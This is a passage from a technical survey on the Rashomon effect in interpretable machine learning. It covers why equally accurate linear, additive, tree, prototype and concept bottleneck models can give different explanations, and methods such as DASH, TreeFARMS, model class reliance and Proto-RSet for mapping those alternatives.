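The theorem applies to any explanation that scores every named feature, such as the weights of a linear model, the average size of each curve's contribution in an additive model, or the concept weights in the last layer of a concept bottleneck model. It doesn't apply directly to a path through a decision tree, a set of prototypes or a selected subgraph, because these don't rank all the features. A simpler version of the argument still holds for them, since a single path cannot correctly describe two trees that reach their predictions by different paths.

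Built-in explanations lack stability when good models disagree. The theorem defines "faithful" more narrowly than usual. A ranking counts as faithful if it agrees with the scores, even if the scores come from a post-hoc method that misdescribes the model.

### What averaging gives up

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. In their method, DASH, a developer trains several models with different seeds, averages each feature's SHAP scores across them, and reports a tie when the remaining difference is too small to be reliable. The deployed model does not change. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, the order of related features flipped 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages of 25 models. In a harder case, tumor perimeter and area, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50.

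For interchangeable features, the result is stable more because they are reported as tied than because the scores are averaged. Two separate averages of 25 models would still put such features in opposite orders half the time, although the differences would be smaller. The tie discards the deployed model's own order, which for five tied features is one of 120 possible orders. If the deployed model relies mainly on perimeter, a report that perimeter and area are equally important accurately summarizes the training recipe but misdescribes that model. Caraker and colleagues therefore suggest also showing the model's own scores, with a warning, when debugging a particular model.

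Additive models can avoid this loss because, as Di Cecco points out in *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026), an average of additive models is itself additive. A developer can deploy the averaged model, whose curves are the averages of the original curves, and its built-in explanation will be faithful to it. The same approach fails for small decision trees, because the average of 25 small trees is not a small tree.

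### Why additive models do not determine their curves

In a linear model, different weights give different predictions unless some features are exact linear combinations of the others. The curves of an additive model are less constrained. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several ways in which different curves can produce the same or nearly the same predictions.

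In the simplest case, adding 5 to the curve for age and subtracting 5 from the curve for income changes no prediction, but it makes age look more favorable for everyone. Developers fix this completely by centering, which means requiring each curve to average zero over the data and moving what is left into the model's constant term.

Many additive models also include terms for pairs of features, and these can absorb the effects of single features. Take a model whose only term is the product $x_1x_2$, where both features average 1. Since

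$$x_1x_2 = 1 + (x_1-1) + (x_2-1) + (x_1-1)(x_2-1)$$

the same model can be presented as a pure interaction or as two straight lines plus a smaller interaction. A stricter form of centering settles the matter by requiring the pair term to average zero over each of its features separately, which selects the version with the straight lines.

Interactions can also be nearly interchangeable with single-feature effects, in which case the predictions differ slightly and centering doesn't help. Di Cecco measured this with a test that exchanges the value of feature $i$ between two data points $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, producing $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$, and computes

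$$Q_i = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) + f(\tilde{x})$$

If the features can take their values in any combination, $Q_i$ is zero for every feature and every pair of points exactly when the model is additive. Di Cecco added the average of $Q_i^2$ as a penalty when training a neural network on California house prices. A mild penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the squared error by only 0.008, from about 0.37. Two networks could therefore be almost equally accurate while one relied heavily on interactions and the other barely used them.

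### Correlated features and concurvity penalties

Centering also fails when the features depend on each other. Suppose some curve $h_1(x_1)$ equals another curve $h_2(x_2)$ throughout the data, a dependence statisticians call concurvity. A developer can then add any multiple of $h_1$ to the first feature's curve and subtract the same multiple of $h_2$ from the second's without changing any prediction.

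Equally accurate models can give different explanations even when the correlation between the features is zero. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which $X_1$ follows a bell curve centered on zero, $X_2$ is the absolute value of $X_1$, and the outcome equals $X_2$. A model can predict perfectly with a straight line for $X_2$, a V-shaped curve for $X_1$, or any mixture of the two.

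Siems and colleagues discourage such mixtures by adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average absolute correlation between the outputs of the curves:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\right|$$

If all these correlations are zero, the curves cannot cancel each other. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so the sum can be constant only if every term is constant. In the absolute-value example, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two curves' outputs from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. Siems and colleagues also report that the penalty made feature importances vary less between initializations.

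When two features are identical, however, the penalty can make the explanations of two models differ completely, even though it gives a cleaner explanation of each model. Siems and colleagues tested this case by training from 40 random initializations in each setting. Models trained without the penalty used both features, while penalized models used one or the other, with no consistent preference. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, the penalized models more often used the feature that determined the outcome.

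Zhang and colleagues give a less extreme example. They simulated an outcome that depends directly on $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, where $X_5$ is the square of $X_3$ plus a little noise. Neural additive models restricted to these three features had an average error of 0.528. Replacing $X_5$ with $X_3$ raised the error to 0.539, an increase about as large as the variation between seeds. They also show that uncorrelated curves can still be related nonlinearly, so a reader still can't separate the effects of two features.

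In practice, the curves may still be similar. Di Cecco compared several ways of fitting additive models, including neural networks with a separate part for each feature and boosted single-split trees, and found that the methods that converged produced similar curves. We should expect this when the features are not too strongly dependent and the data are plentiful, because the best centered additive fit is then well determined.

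### Right labels from the wrong concepts

In concept models, the training task can allow a score that doesn't match its name. Some developers have no concept labels and train only on final answers, using a known rule that connects the concepts to those answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that reports a red light whenever it detects either one will always stop correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it will give a red light as the reason.

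Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It doesn't affect accuracy until the rule changes. If a developer reuses the same concept scores in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when people are in the road.

Shortcuts are possible whenever the rule gives the same label to two different combinations of concepts. A model that confuses those combinations fits the labels as well as the correct model, and even unlimited data of the same kind will not distinguish the two models. Suppose an image shows two binary digits and the label indicates whether they differ. The pairs 01 and 10 share one label, and 00 and 11 share the other. A sufficiently flexible model can read each of the four images as either pair with the right label. This gives $2^4 = 16$ perfectly accurate models, 15 of which misread the digits in at least one image.

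Restricting the model leaves fewer possible readings. If one network must read each digit separately, only two of the 16 remain, the correct one and one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. A single labeled digit then rules out the reversed reading. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) makes the same point about handwritten digits in general, where one labeled image of each digit can be enough to identify the correct reading.

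The number grows when the model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts, the case studied in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. If the rule in the two-digit example is a table that the model fills in, there are 168 perfectly accurate combinations of reading and rule. Only eight are equivalent to the correct solution, differing from it in the order of the digits or in which symbol stands for 0.

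The same paper proves that shortcuts cannot occur under certain conditions. The input must determine the true concepts, and the concepts must determine the label. A count like the one above must give zero shortcuts among models that assign each input definite concepts. The final layer must also give no advantage to a model that spreads probability across concept combinations with different labels. Under these conditions, every model that fits the label distribution perfectly has the right concepts and rule, up to renaming.

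The paper's experiments agree with the theory. One task, adding two handwritten digits, provably has no shortcuts. A concept bottleneck model trained on it without concept labels scored 0.98 for its answers and 0.99 for its concepts, where 1 is perfect. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd or even, the same design scored 0.90 for answers and 0.09 for concepts.

In theory, labeling every concept prevents a model from learning the wrong meanings for them, but it doesn't determine how the final layer uses the concepts. If wing pattern and beak shape almost always occur together, the final layer can rely on either, just as a linear model can with two correlated features. In a version of the odd-or-even task that left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one, a model with complete concept labels scored 0.97 on familiar pairs and 0.40 on the missing ones. It reached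 0.97 on both only when the researchers also supervised the rule.

Even when shortcuts exist, retrained models may not take different ones. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes that a model that predicts its concepts independently commits to one of the possible meanings with no evidence for it. Training may still lead to the same meaning every time. In the odd-or-even task, most models merged many digits into a few concepts, which suggests a shared preference for simple solutions. Their explanations could be wrong but still quite stable across retrainings.

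### When there is only one solution

Some models, such as linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, do not depend on the seed because their loss is strictly convex. This means that the midpoint between any two different sets of weights has a lower loss than the average of their losses. Two different sets of weights therefore cannot both be best, because their midpoint would be better. The squared error in the opening example is strictly convex even without a penalty, provided the features are not perfectly correlated.

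On fixed data, there is therefore only one best pair of weights, even at a correlation of 0.95. At that correlation, the first weight ranges from 0.28 to 0.92 across the Rashomon set.

A new data sample does move the solution. With $n$ cases and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two fitted weights varies across samples with variance of about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

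With 1,000 cases, noise of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the estimated difference between the weights has a standard deviation of 0.2, which equals the true difference. The estimated weights would be in the wrong order in about 16% of samples. With 10,000 cases, this would happen in fewer than one in 1,000 samples. More data therefore make retrained models agree, but do not narrow the range of weights that a fixed tolerance allows.

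If the two features are identical, many pairs of weights are equally good. A small penalty on squared weights makes the solution unique again by splitting the weight equally between them. The explanation is then perfectly stable, but the equal split comes from the penalty and is not evidence about the features.

Sparsity, which limits how many features a model may use, can also narrow the choice. If the model in the opening example may use only one feature and the correlation is 0.95, the best model with the first feature has an error 0.016 above that of the two-feature model, and the best with the second is 0.035 above it. With a tolerance of 0.01 around the best one-feature model, only the first feature qualifies, so the ranking can no longer flip. But above a correlation of about 0.975, both features qualify, and two equally good models can have no feature in common.

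Whether explanations differ also depends on how the developer imposes sparsity. A common choice is the lasso, a linear model with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. The lasso does not always keep just one feature from each correlated group. With the data distribution of the opening example, a moderate penalty reduces both weights by the same amount, and the second weight reaches zero only when the penalty is strong enough. Caraker and colleagues state that the lasso always keeps exactly one, which would make its rankings especially unstable.

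### Noise and the size of the Rashomon set

Random errors in the labels make more models count as equally good. Suppose each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability $q$, where $q$ is less than one half. A model with an error rate of $L$ on correct labels has an error rate of

$$q + (1-2q)L$$

on the noisy ones, so every difference between two models shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$. If 20% of labels are wrong, a gap of five percentage points becomes three. A tolerance of three points then admits every model that would have been within five points on clean labels. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, accordingly cite a theorem that random label noise cannot shrink the Rashomon set when the error is measured over the whole population.

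Semenova and colleagues prove that such noise also increases the variance of each model's loss, which makes accuracy on the training data a less reliable guide to accuracy on new data. They argue that analysts respond by choosing simpler classes of model, such as shallower trees. In simpler classes, a larger fraction of the models tends to be nearly as good as the best. They observe this on 19 data sets and prove it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

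For linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, Semenova and colleagues prove that noise in the features reduces the volume of the set of good models but increases the fraction of candidate models that are good. The fraction rises because the space of candidate models shrinks faster than the set of good ones.

A ranking can become easier to reverse even when the set of equally accurate models shrinks. In the opening example, when the features have a correlation of 0.95, adding independent noise of variance 0.05 to both reduces the largest shift within the tolerance from 0.32 to 0.22. But the best weights also move closer together, to about 0.54 and 0.44, and the increase in error needed to reverse their order falls from 0.001 to 0.0005.

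## Mapping the set of equally good models

For a few kinds of model, researchers can compute the Rashomon set, or a large part of it, and see directly which alternative explanations exist. If every decision tree in the set uses previous arrests, no equally good tree leaves that information out. If some trees don't use it, a developer can read those trees to see what they use instead.

The share of models in the set that have a particular explanation can differ from the probability that retraining will produce a model with that explanation. The set might contain a million trees that split first on age and ten that split first on income, and a program that searches for the best tree could still return one of the ten every time.

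### Listing every good decision tree

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, cite a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible decision trees for a data set with only 20 yes-or-no features, even if no tree may ask more than four questions in a row. Nobody can check that many trees individually. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, rule out most of them in large groups instead. Their program, TreeFARMS, was the first to list the complete Rashomon set of sparse trees. It gives each tree $t$ the score

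$$\mathrm{Obj}(t) = \text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty for each leaf. A tree belongs to the set if its score is at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times the best possible score, so the tolerance is relative. If the best score is 0.30 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the limit is 0.33.

The program first finds the best tree, which sets the limit. It then builds trees one question at a time, dividing the leaves of each partial tree into finished ones and ones it may still split. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and a partial tree has four leaves, and the finished ones already misclassify 30% of the data. Even if the other leaves make no errors, the score will be at least 0.34. If that is above the limit, the program can discard this tree and every tree grown from it. It tightens the bound by looking for cases with identical features but different outcomes, because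 any tree must misclassify some of them.

Different trees often contain the same subtree, so the program stores each subtree once and records which splits lead to it. It can then count the trees, or draw random ones, without writing them all out. The search makes no random choices, so it gives the same set every time.

TreeFARMS accepts only yes-or-no features, which limits the explanations it can find. When Xin and colleagues tested it on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, they divided age at 21, 23, 26 and 46, so no tree in their set could split people at age 30. Heile and colleagues removed this restriction by using the order of the possible cut-offs. Suppose a split at one age gives a score of 85, counted in errors and penalties, when the limit is 75. Moving the cut-off past 8 people can lower the score by at most 8, to 77, so the program can skip that cut-off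 without testing it. It must test a cut-off 12 people away, which could lower the score to 73.

This makes exact enumeration much faster. On a bike-sharing data set with 279 possible cut-offs, Heile and colleagues' program took 23 minutes on average. The program from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which produces trees from best to worst so that a user can stop at any point, took 24 hours. TreeFARMS did not finish within the limits of 100 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory.

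Exact enumeration still fails on larger problems, such as a credit data set with 174,581 possible cut-offs. Heile and colleagues handled that data set in about a minute with an approximation based on *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026). The approximation completes each partial tree with a quick rule of thumb and drops it if the result exceeds the limit, so it can discard good trees. Across 20 data sets and three leaf penalties, their two more careful approximations recovered on average at least 94.5% of the known trees in every case. Where no exact method finished, "known" means found by the best approximation, so the true figure could be lower.

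Heile and colleagues also measured what coarse cut-offs leave out. On eight data sets, they began with few cut-offs or none and gradually added the rest. As they did, the sets of equally good trees grew, used more features and gave more people conflicting predictions. Most of the important features appeared early, but on some data sets new ones were still appearing late. A feature missing from a set computed with coarse cut-offs may therefore appear in equally good trees that the program never considered.

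### How large and how varied the sets are

The size of a Rashomon set depends heavily on the leaf penalty and the tolerance. For the COMPAS data, which cover 6,907 people and 12 yes-or-no features, a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% admit about $10^{12}$ trees. This tolerance is generous, since trees scoring 0.40 would qualify if the best score were 0.35. Rudin and colleagues show an interactive map of only the 1,365 best trees for the same data. Even a small data set with a tighter tolerance can have a huge set. Monk2, a benchmark problem with 169 cases and 11 features, has about $10^8$ trees within 10% of the best score.

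These counts overstate the variety of explanations. A tree that splits on question A and then on question B in both branches sorts people into the same four groups as a tree that splits on B first and then on A. The enumeration counts these as two trees, although both give each person the same prediction based on the same two answers. Other trees differ only in a leaf that few people reach.

Ordinary tree-building methods find very few of the trees in these sets. Xin and colleagues ran four methods for about as long as the enumeration took, 46 seconds for Monk2. A method that samples trees at random, favoring statistically plausible ones, found 488 distinct trees, and the other methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees were too poor to belong to the Rashomon set. On one data set, a random forest, which builds each tree from a random part of the data, produced 767 distinct trees, of which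 196 belonged to the set.

One of the four methods closely resembles retraining an interpretable model. Xin and colleagues repeatedly drew a random sample three-quarters the size of the data and found the provably best tree for it. On one data set, many samples led to the same tree, so the method produced only ten distinct trees, nine of them in the Rashomon set. Retraining can therefore return only a few different trees even when the Rashomon set is very large.

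Xin and colleagues also prove a connection between the set and retraining. Removing $k$ of $n$ cases changes any tree's error rate by at most $k/n$. The tree that is best on the remaining cases scores at least as well there as the original best tree $t^*$. On the full data, it can therefore be worse than $t^*$ by at most $2k/n$, which places it in the original Rashomon set whenever

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{2k}{n \times \mathrm{Obj}(t^*)}$$

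If the best score is 0.30, a tolerance of 7% is enough for the set to include every tree that could become the best after any 1% of the cases are removed. A developer could inspect the set to see which explanations such a small change might produce. The guarantee is of little use for larger changes, because if a quarter of the cases were removed, the set would have to include trees with scores up to 0.80.

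### Model class reliance

Nobody can read a trillion trees, so researchers need a way to summarize them. Fisher and colleagues proposed one that considers each feature separately. To measure how much a model $f$ relies on a feature, they replace each person's value with that of another, randomly chosen person and see how much the loss increases:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{original loss}}$$

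A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio across the Rashomon set:

$$\left[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\right]$$

Every good model relies on the feature if the minimum is high, and none relies on it much if the maximum is close to 1. If the range is wide, the feature's importance depends on which good model the developer has.

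In the linear model, the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the features have a correlation of 0.95, and the tolerance is 0.01. If the noise has variance 1, scrambling the first feature multiplies the best model's error by 1.72. Across the Rashomon set, this ratio ranges from 1.17 to 2.63 for the first feature and from 1.02 to 1.99 for the second. No good model can ignore both features, because the models that rely least on the first rely most on the second. The separate ranges don't show this relationship.

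Fisher and colleagues worked out how to compute the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but not for neural networks. Xin and colleagues computed it exactly for sparse trees by measuring every tree in the set. They did this for COMPAS and for a survey about whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, both with a tolerance of 5%. In the coupon data, two features that record how often a driver visits bars had by far the highest minimums and maximums. They were the most important features in every good tree, so an explanation that cites them will probably still hold after any retraining that produces a good tree. In the COMPAS data, features that count previous offenses generally had high maximums, which shows only that they are very important in some good trees.

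Different types of model can vary even more. Rudin and colleagues measured how much four types of model with similar accuracy relied on three features of the FICO loan data. One type was a support vector machine, which classifies a case by its similarity to selected training cases.

| Model | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Revolving debt as a share of the credit limit |
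|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the debt feature raises the loss of logistic regression by 23% but does not change the loss of the additive model. Rudin and colleagues trained each type of model on five splits of the data, and the standard errors of the average reliance were at most 0.02. Retraining the same type of model on another split therefore changed its average reliance very little compared with switching to another, equally accurate type.

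Model class reliance can also help with a model that nobody outside a company can inspect. To estimate how much the COMPAS tool relies on race and sex, Fisher and colleagues computed the range of reliance across a flexible class of models that predict the tool's scores well. They assumed that at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as the tool does, and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. If the tool works in a way that no model in the class can match, the assumption could be wrong and the tool's reliance might lie outside the range.

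### Additive models

A program can list trees because there are finitely many. The curves of an additive model can move up or down by any amount, so even a narrow tolerance allows infinitely many models, and researchers have to describe the set as a region.

The two-feature linear model shows what such a region looks like. If $a$ and $b$ are its weights, the pairs within the tolerance satisfy

$$(a-0.6)^2 + (b-0.4)^2 + 2\rho(a-0.6)(b-0.4) \le 0.01$$

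The set of equally good models is a filled ellipse centered on the best pair of weights. At a correlation of 0.95, it extends 0.45 from the center in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls, but only 0.07 in the direction where both rise together. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights much more precisely than how it divides between the two features. In every model in the set, the two features together raise the prediction, but which feature ranks higher can vary.

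The same geometry applies to curves. If each curve is a staircase whose steps are at fixed places, the step heights are weights, and features that can substitute for each other again stretch the region. Fitting a sparse additive model also means choosing which features to use and where to put the steps. Each combination of choices has its own region, and the full Rashomon set is the union of these regions.

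Rudin and colleagues describe a 2023 algorithm for sparse additive models as the second, after TreeFARMS, to find all the good models in a nontrivial class. They report that it takes minutes on most problems of reasonable size. As in the linear example, these sets can contain widely differing models even when the loss is strictly convex and retraining with a new seed therefore gives the same model.

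### Prototype networks

Donnelly and colleagues adapted this approach to prototype networks in a method called Proto-RSet. They first train one ordinary ProtoPNet as a reference, then hold its backbone and prototypes fixed so that only the weights of the final layer can vary. Every model in the resulting set computes the same similarity scores between a photograph and the reference patches, and the models differ only in how much weight they give each score.

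Let $\ell(w)$ be the training loss with final-layer weights $w$, and let $w^*$ be the best weights. Near $w^*$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \nabla\ell(w^*)^\top (w-w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H (w-w^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(w^*)$ is the slope of the loss at the best weights. It equals zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would improve them. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives and describes how steeply the loss curves upward in each direction. If $\theta$ is the largest loss allowed, the good models are those with

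$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H (w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

This is an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in many dimensions. In most of the experiments, $\theta$ was 1.1 times the best loss. This tolerance applies to the training loss, and the researchers checked test accuracy separately.

A bird model with ten prototypes for each of 200 species has 2,000 prototypes. If each prototype could count for or against every species, the model would have 400,000 weights, and the Hessian would take about 0.64 terabytes at four bytes per number. Donnelly and colleagues usually let a prototype count only toward its own species. This leaves 2,000 weights and a Hessian of 16 megabytes, but it excludes any model that rejects a species because the bird resembles a different one.

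To find good models that do not use prototype $j$, the method looks for the part of the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. With $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ as the $j$-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian, the best model there has a loss higher than the minimum by

$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

If this exceeds the tolerance, every model in the set needs the prototype. Otherwise, the other weights shift to compensate for its absence. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.95, removing the second feature would raise the first weight from 0.6 to 0.98, but the tolerance of 0.01 rules this out.

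Donnelly and colleagues tested the method in 18 settings, combining photographs of birds, cars and dogs with six backbones. Finding each reference network took 72 hours on a graphics processor, but computing its ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one after another, and test accuracy stayed level or improved slightly. The bird models had at least 1,600 prototypes, so 100 is a small share. Near-duplicate prototypes, which are common in ProtoPNet, would also make removal easier.

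Some removals changed the explanation considerably. When Donnelly and colleagues removed prototype 414 from one model, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled, although the two prototypes looked fairly different. In another model, which identified a least auklet, removing prototype 13 raised the weight of prototype 12 from 5.014 to 9.029. The versions before and after each removal both count as good, so equally good models can give the same visible part quite different weights as evidence for the same species.

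A study of skin lesions shows how much these results depend on the fixed prototypes. The reference network had 21 prototypes, and the researchers wanted to remove ten that duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. They removed nine, and test accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method identified the tenth as necessary, and forcing its removal reduced accuracy to 57.9%. The researchers then added 25 prototypes taken from random patches of the training images. This let them remove all ten original targets, along with nine unsuitable new prototypes, and still match the reference network's accuracy.

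Proto-RSet therefore does not account for variation in the backbone and the prototypes, where a new seed can have a substantial effect. It shows that alternative weightings exist for one set of prototypes, but it does not estimate how much the prototypes of two separately trained networks would differ.

### Concept bottleneck models

Equally good concept bottleneck models can differ in how they detect concepts as well as in how they weight them. Computing the whole Rashomon set is infeasible, so Feng and colleagues search for a small number of good models that differ as much as possible. They call the result a Rashomon slice.

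Their method trains ten models at once. The models share a pretrained image network whose weights stay frozen. Each model $m$ adds its own small correction $U_m V_m$ to some of the network's weight matrices, where $U_m$ and $V_m$ are thin matrices with few trainable numbers. Each model also has its own concept predictors and its own linear layer from concepts to labels. Training minimizes

$$\max_m L_Y^{(m)} + \lambda \max_m L_C^{(m)} - \alpha\,(1 - \bar{s})$$

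Here $L_Y^{(m)}$ is the label loss of model $m$, $L_C^{(m)}$ is its concept loss, and $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine similarity between the concept scores of two models. The factor $\lambda$ was 1, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly training rewards differences. The objective uses the largest loss among the ten models, so it changes if any model becomes much worse than the others.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues trained ten ordinary concept bottleneck models with different random seeds, which is the closest the study comes to normal retraining. Each used the same type of pretrained network, but training could adjust all of its weights. The seed model that did best on the validation data served as the reference, and a model from either group qualified if its combined error rate was within 0.03 of the reference's.

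The researchers used SHAP to list the ten most important concepts for each qualifying model and counted how many different concepts appeared on at least one list. If all the lists were identical, the count would be ten. If ten lists were random selections from 85 concepts, the expected count would be

$$85\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{75}{85}\right)^{10}\right) \approx 61$$

The table compares this chance value with the actual counts for three data sets: AwA2 (photographs of 50 kinds of animal), the bird photographs, and HAM10000 (skin-lesion images).

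| Data set | Concepts available | Ten random lists | Seed models | Diversified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 85 | 61 | 43 | 59 |
| Birds | 312 | 87 | 51 | 63 |
| HAM10000 | 139 | 73 | 36 | 57 |

On AwA2, the diversified models' lists overlapped hardly more than random lists would. The seed models' lists overlapped more but were far from identical. The chance values assume that all ten models qualified. With only six qualifying seed models, they would be 45, 55 and 50, still above the seed models' counts. We should expect some overlap anyway, because a concept that distinguishes few classes is unlikely to rank highly in any model.

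The count is less informative when there are few concepts to choose from. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with only six concepts, both groups of models covered all six. Feng and colleagues also tried obtaining several models with less computation by training one network and switching off different random units each time it made predictions. On AwA2, the qualifying versions covered only 19 concepts, fewer than half as many as the seed models.

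The seed models agreed more closely about which concepts were present. Feng and colleagues compared concept scores for two pairs of easily confused animals. For indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, cosine similarity averaged 0.80 between seed models and 0.61 between diversified ones. For bobcats and leopards, the averages were 0.85 and 0.16. Compared with the lists on AwA2, the 0.85 suggests that seed models can detect much the same concepts but weight them differently when choosing a label. The comparison is imperfect because the lists cover all 50 animals and the similarity covers only two.

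The diversified models' concept predictions were nearly as accurate as those of the other models, so they must usually have agreed on which concepts were present, such as whether an animal has spots. Their similarity could still be as low as 0.16 because cosine similarity depends on the size of the scores, while a concept counts as present whenever its score is positive. If one model gives two concepts scores of 5 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 5, both predict that the two concepts are present, but their similarity is only 0.38.

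Two models can score a concept differently and still rely on it equally. If one model's score for a concept is five times the other's, but its weight in the final layer is one fifth as large, the concept contributes the same amount in both. Two models with identical explanations could therefore show low similarity between their concept scores. Comparing contributions, the products of scores and weights, avoids this problem.

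An experiment on tigers gives better evidence that the diversified models differ in their reasoning. Feng and colleagues took eight concepts, including stripes, claws and orange color, and reversed the signs of five of their scores at a time, turning "present" into "absent" or the reverse. When the same five scores were reversed, some models lost no accuracy on tigers, while others lost up to 99.5 percentage points. Rescaling a score and its weight would not affect this test, so the models must have depended on different concepts. They describe the test only for the diversified models, so it is unknown how much seed models would differ.

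They also checked whether the models' diversity came from extra information hidden in the concept scores. For instance, a "stripes" score might reveal more about the species than the true presence of stripes does, a problem known as leakage. They measured leakage as the information a predicted concept carries about the label minus the information the true concept carries. On AwA2, it averaged 0.157 in the diversified models and 0.184 in similar models trained without the diversity term, so diversity did not come with more leakage.

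A larger $\alpha$ generally made the models more different but reduced concept accuracy, and on the bird photographs high values could take models outside the tolerance. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of models on CIFAR-10 from 10 to 30, the test loss rose slightly and the models became more alike in which concepts they used.

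## Retraining with a new random seed: prototypes and learned concepts

Proto-RSet keeps a network's backbone and prototypes fixed, whereas ordinary retraining changes both. Researchers have seldom measured how much the prototypes change. The evidence is much better for sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary entries, like prototypes, are learned without human labels.

### Where chance enters a prototype network

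Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how ProtoPNet is built in stages. The prototypes start with random values, as do the two small layers between them and the pretrained backbone. In the final layer, each prototype starts with a fixed weight of 1 toward its own species and −0.5 toward every other.

The first stage trains the backbone, the new layers and the prototypes together. Besides the classification error, the objective includes a cluster loss:

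$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in Z_i} \lVert z - p \rVert^2$$

Here $Z_i$ is the set of patches in photograph $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its species. The loss is small if every photograph has a patch close to at least one of these prototypes. Another term pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. Neither term specifies which part of the bird a prototype should represent. For woodpeckers, a single prototype for the head could bring the cluster loss close to zero, whatever the other nine prototypes had learned.

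The random starting values can matter because the cluster loss acts only on the prototype closest to each photograph. If prototype 3 starts nearest to the head patches, training moves it closer, and it will probably remain the closest. The order of the photographs can also influence which prototype is closest early in training. Once a head prototype separates woodpeckers from similar species, adding a wing prototype may reduce the error very little. One run could therefore end with prototypes for the head and the wing, and another with several nearly identical head prototypes.

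The second stage moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species. The bird data set has about 30 training photographs per species, and a 7 × 7 grid on each gives about 1,470 candidate patches, many of which show the same part. If a head prototype is 0.30 away from a patch in one photograph and 0.31 away from a patch in another, a slight difference in training could reverse that order, and the user would see a different picture for a prototype with the same role.

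The program then refits the final layer. Developers can also prune the network by removing prototypes that respond mostly to the background. A prototype close to the removal threshold might be kept in one run and removed in the next.

ProtoPool has another source of randomness because its species share prototypes. Each species has a fixed number of slots, and each slot begins as a probability distribution over all the prototypes. Training adds random noise to these choices and gradually reduces it until each slot settles on one prototype. The noise can therefore affect which species share a prototype.

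Other designs have fewer sources of randomness. KMEx, which Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) present in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, keeps the feature extractor of an ordinary trained network and replaces only the classifier. It groups each class's training images into clusters, uses the cluster centers as prototypes, and assigns a new image the class of the nearest prototype. If the feature extractor stays the same, only the clustering can vary between runs. Repeating only the clustering would show how much variation comes from choosing the prototypes and how much from retraining the network.

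### Comparisons between runs

There is little direct evidence on whether prototypes recur. Nauta and Seifert cite two comparisons but give no figures for either. The ProtoTree comparison evaluated latent distances (distances in the network's internal feature space), but the review does not specify which ones. Distances from each prototype to its nearest image patch would show how closely the displayed pictures represent the prototypes in each run. Distances between prototypes of different networks would be hard to interpret, because separately trained networks need not use the same coordinates.

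In the ProtoPool comparison, the design accounts for part of the agreement between runs. If 200 species have ten slots each and there are 200 prototypes, the average prototype must fill ten slots in every run. The distribution around that average can vary, so its similarity across runs is a real finding, but only about how many classes share a prototype. Two runs could have the same distribution even if a widely shared prototype showed a dark wing in one and a pointed beak in the other.

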